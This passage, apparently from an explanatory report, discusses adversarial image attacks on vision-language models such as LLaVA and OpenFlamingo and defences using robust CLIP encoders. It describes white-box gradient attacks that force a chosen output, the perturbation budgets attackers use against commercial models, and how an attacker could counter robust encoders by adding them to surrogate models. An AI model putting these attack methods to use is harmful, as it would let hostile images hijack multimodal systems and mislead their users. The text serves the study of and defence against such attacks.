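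They tested it inside two open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with white-box attacks that computed gradients through the whole model, a much stronger test than a picture transferred from an attack on another model. Attacks that had made LLaVA write a chosen sentence largely failed with the robust encoder, though LLaVA's descriptions of clean pictures became somewhat worse. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) went further, training CLIP adversarially from the start on web-scale data and then training the complete vision-language model on attacked pictures too. It reports large gains in robustness over earlier encoders.

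The main tests of Schlarmann's encoder used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while attackers of commercial models use 8/255 or 16/255. Robust classifiers lose accuracy quickly as the budget grows, and there is no reason to expect encoders to differ. Adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP encoders would probably transfer badly to a robust one, as Djilani and colleagues found between ordinary and robust classifiers. But the robust encoders are also public, so an attacker who suspected a company had adopted one could add it to the surrogate models.
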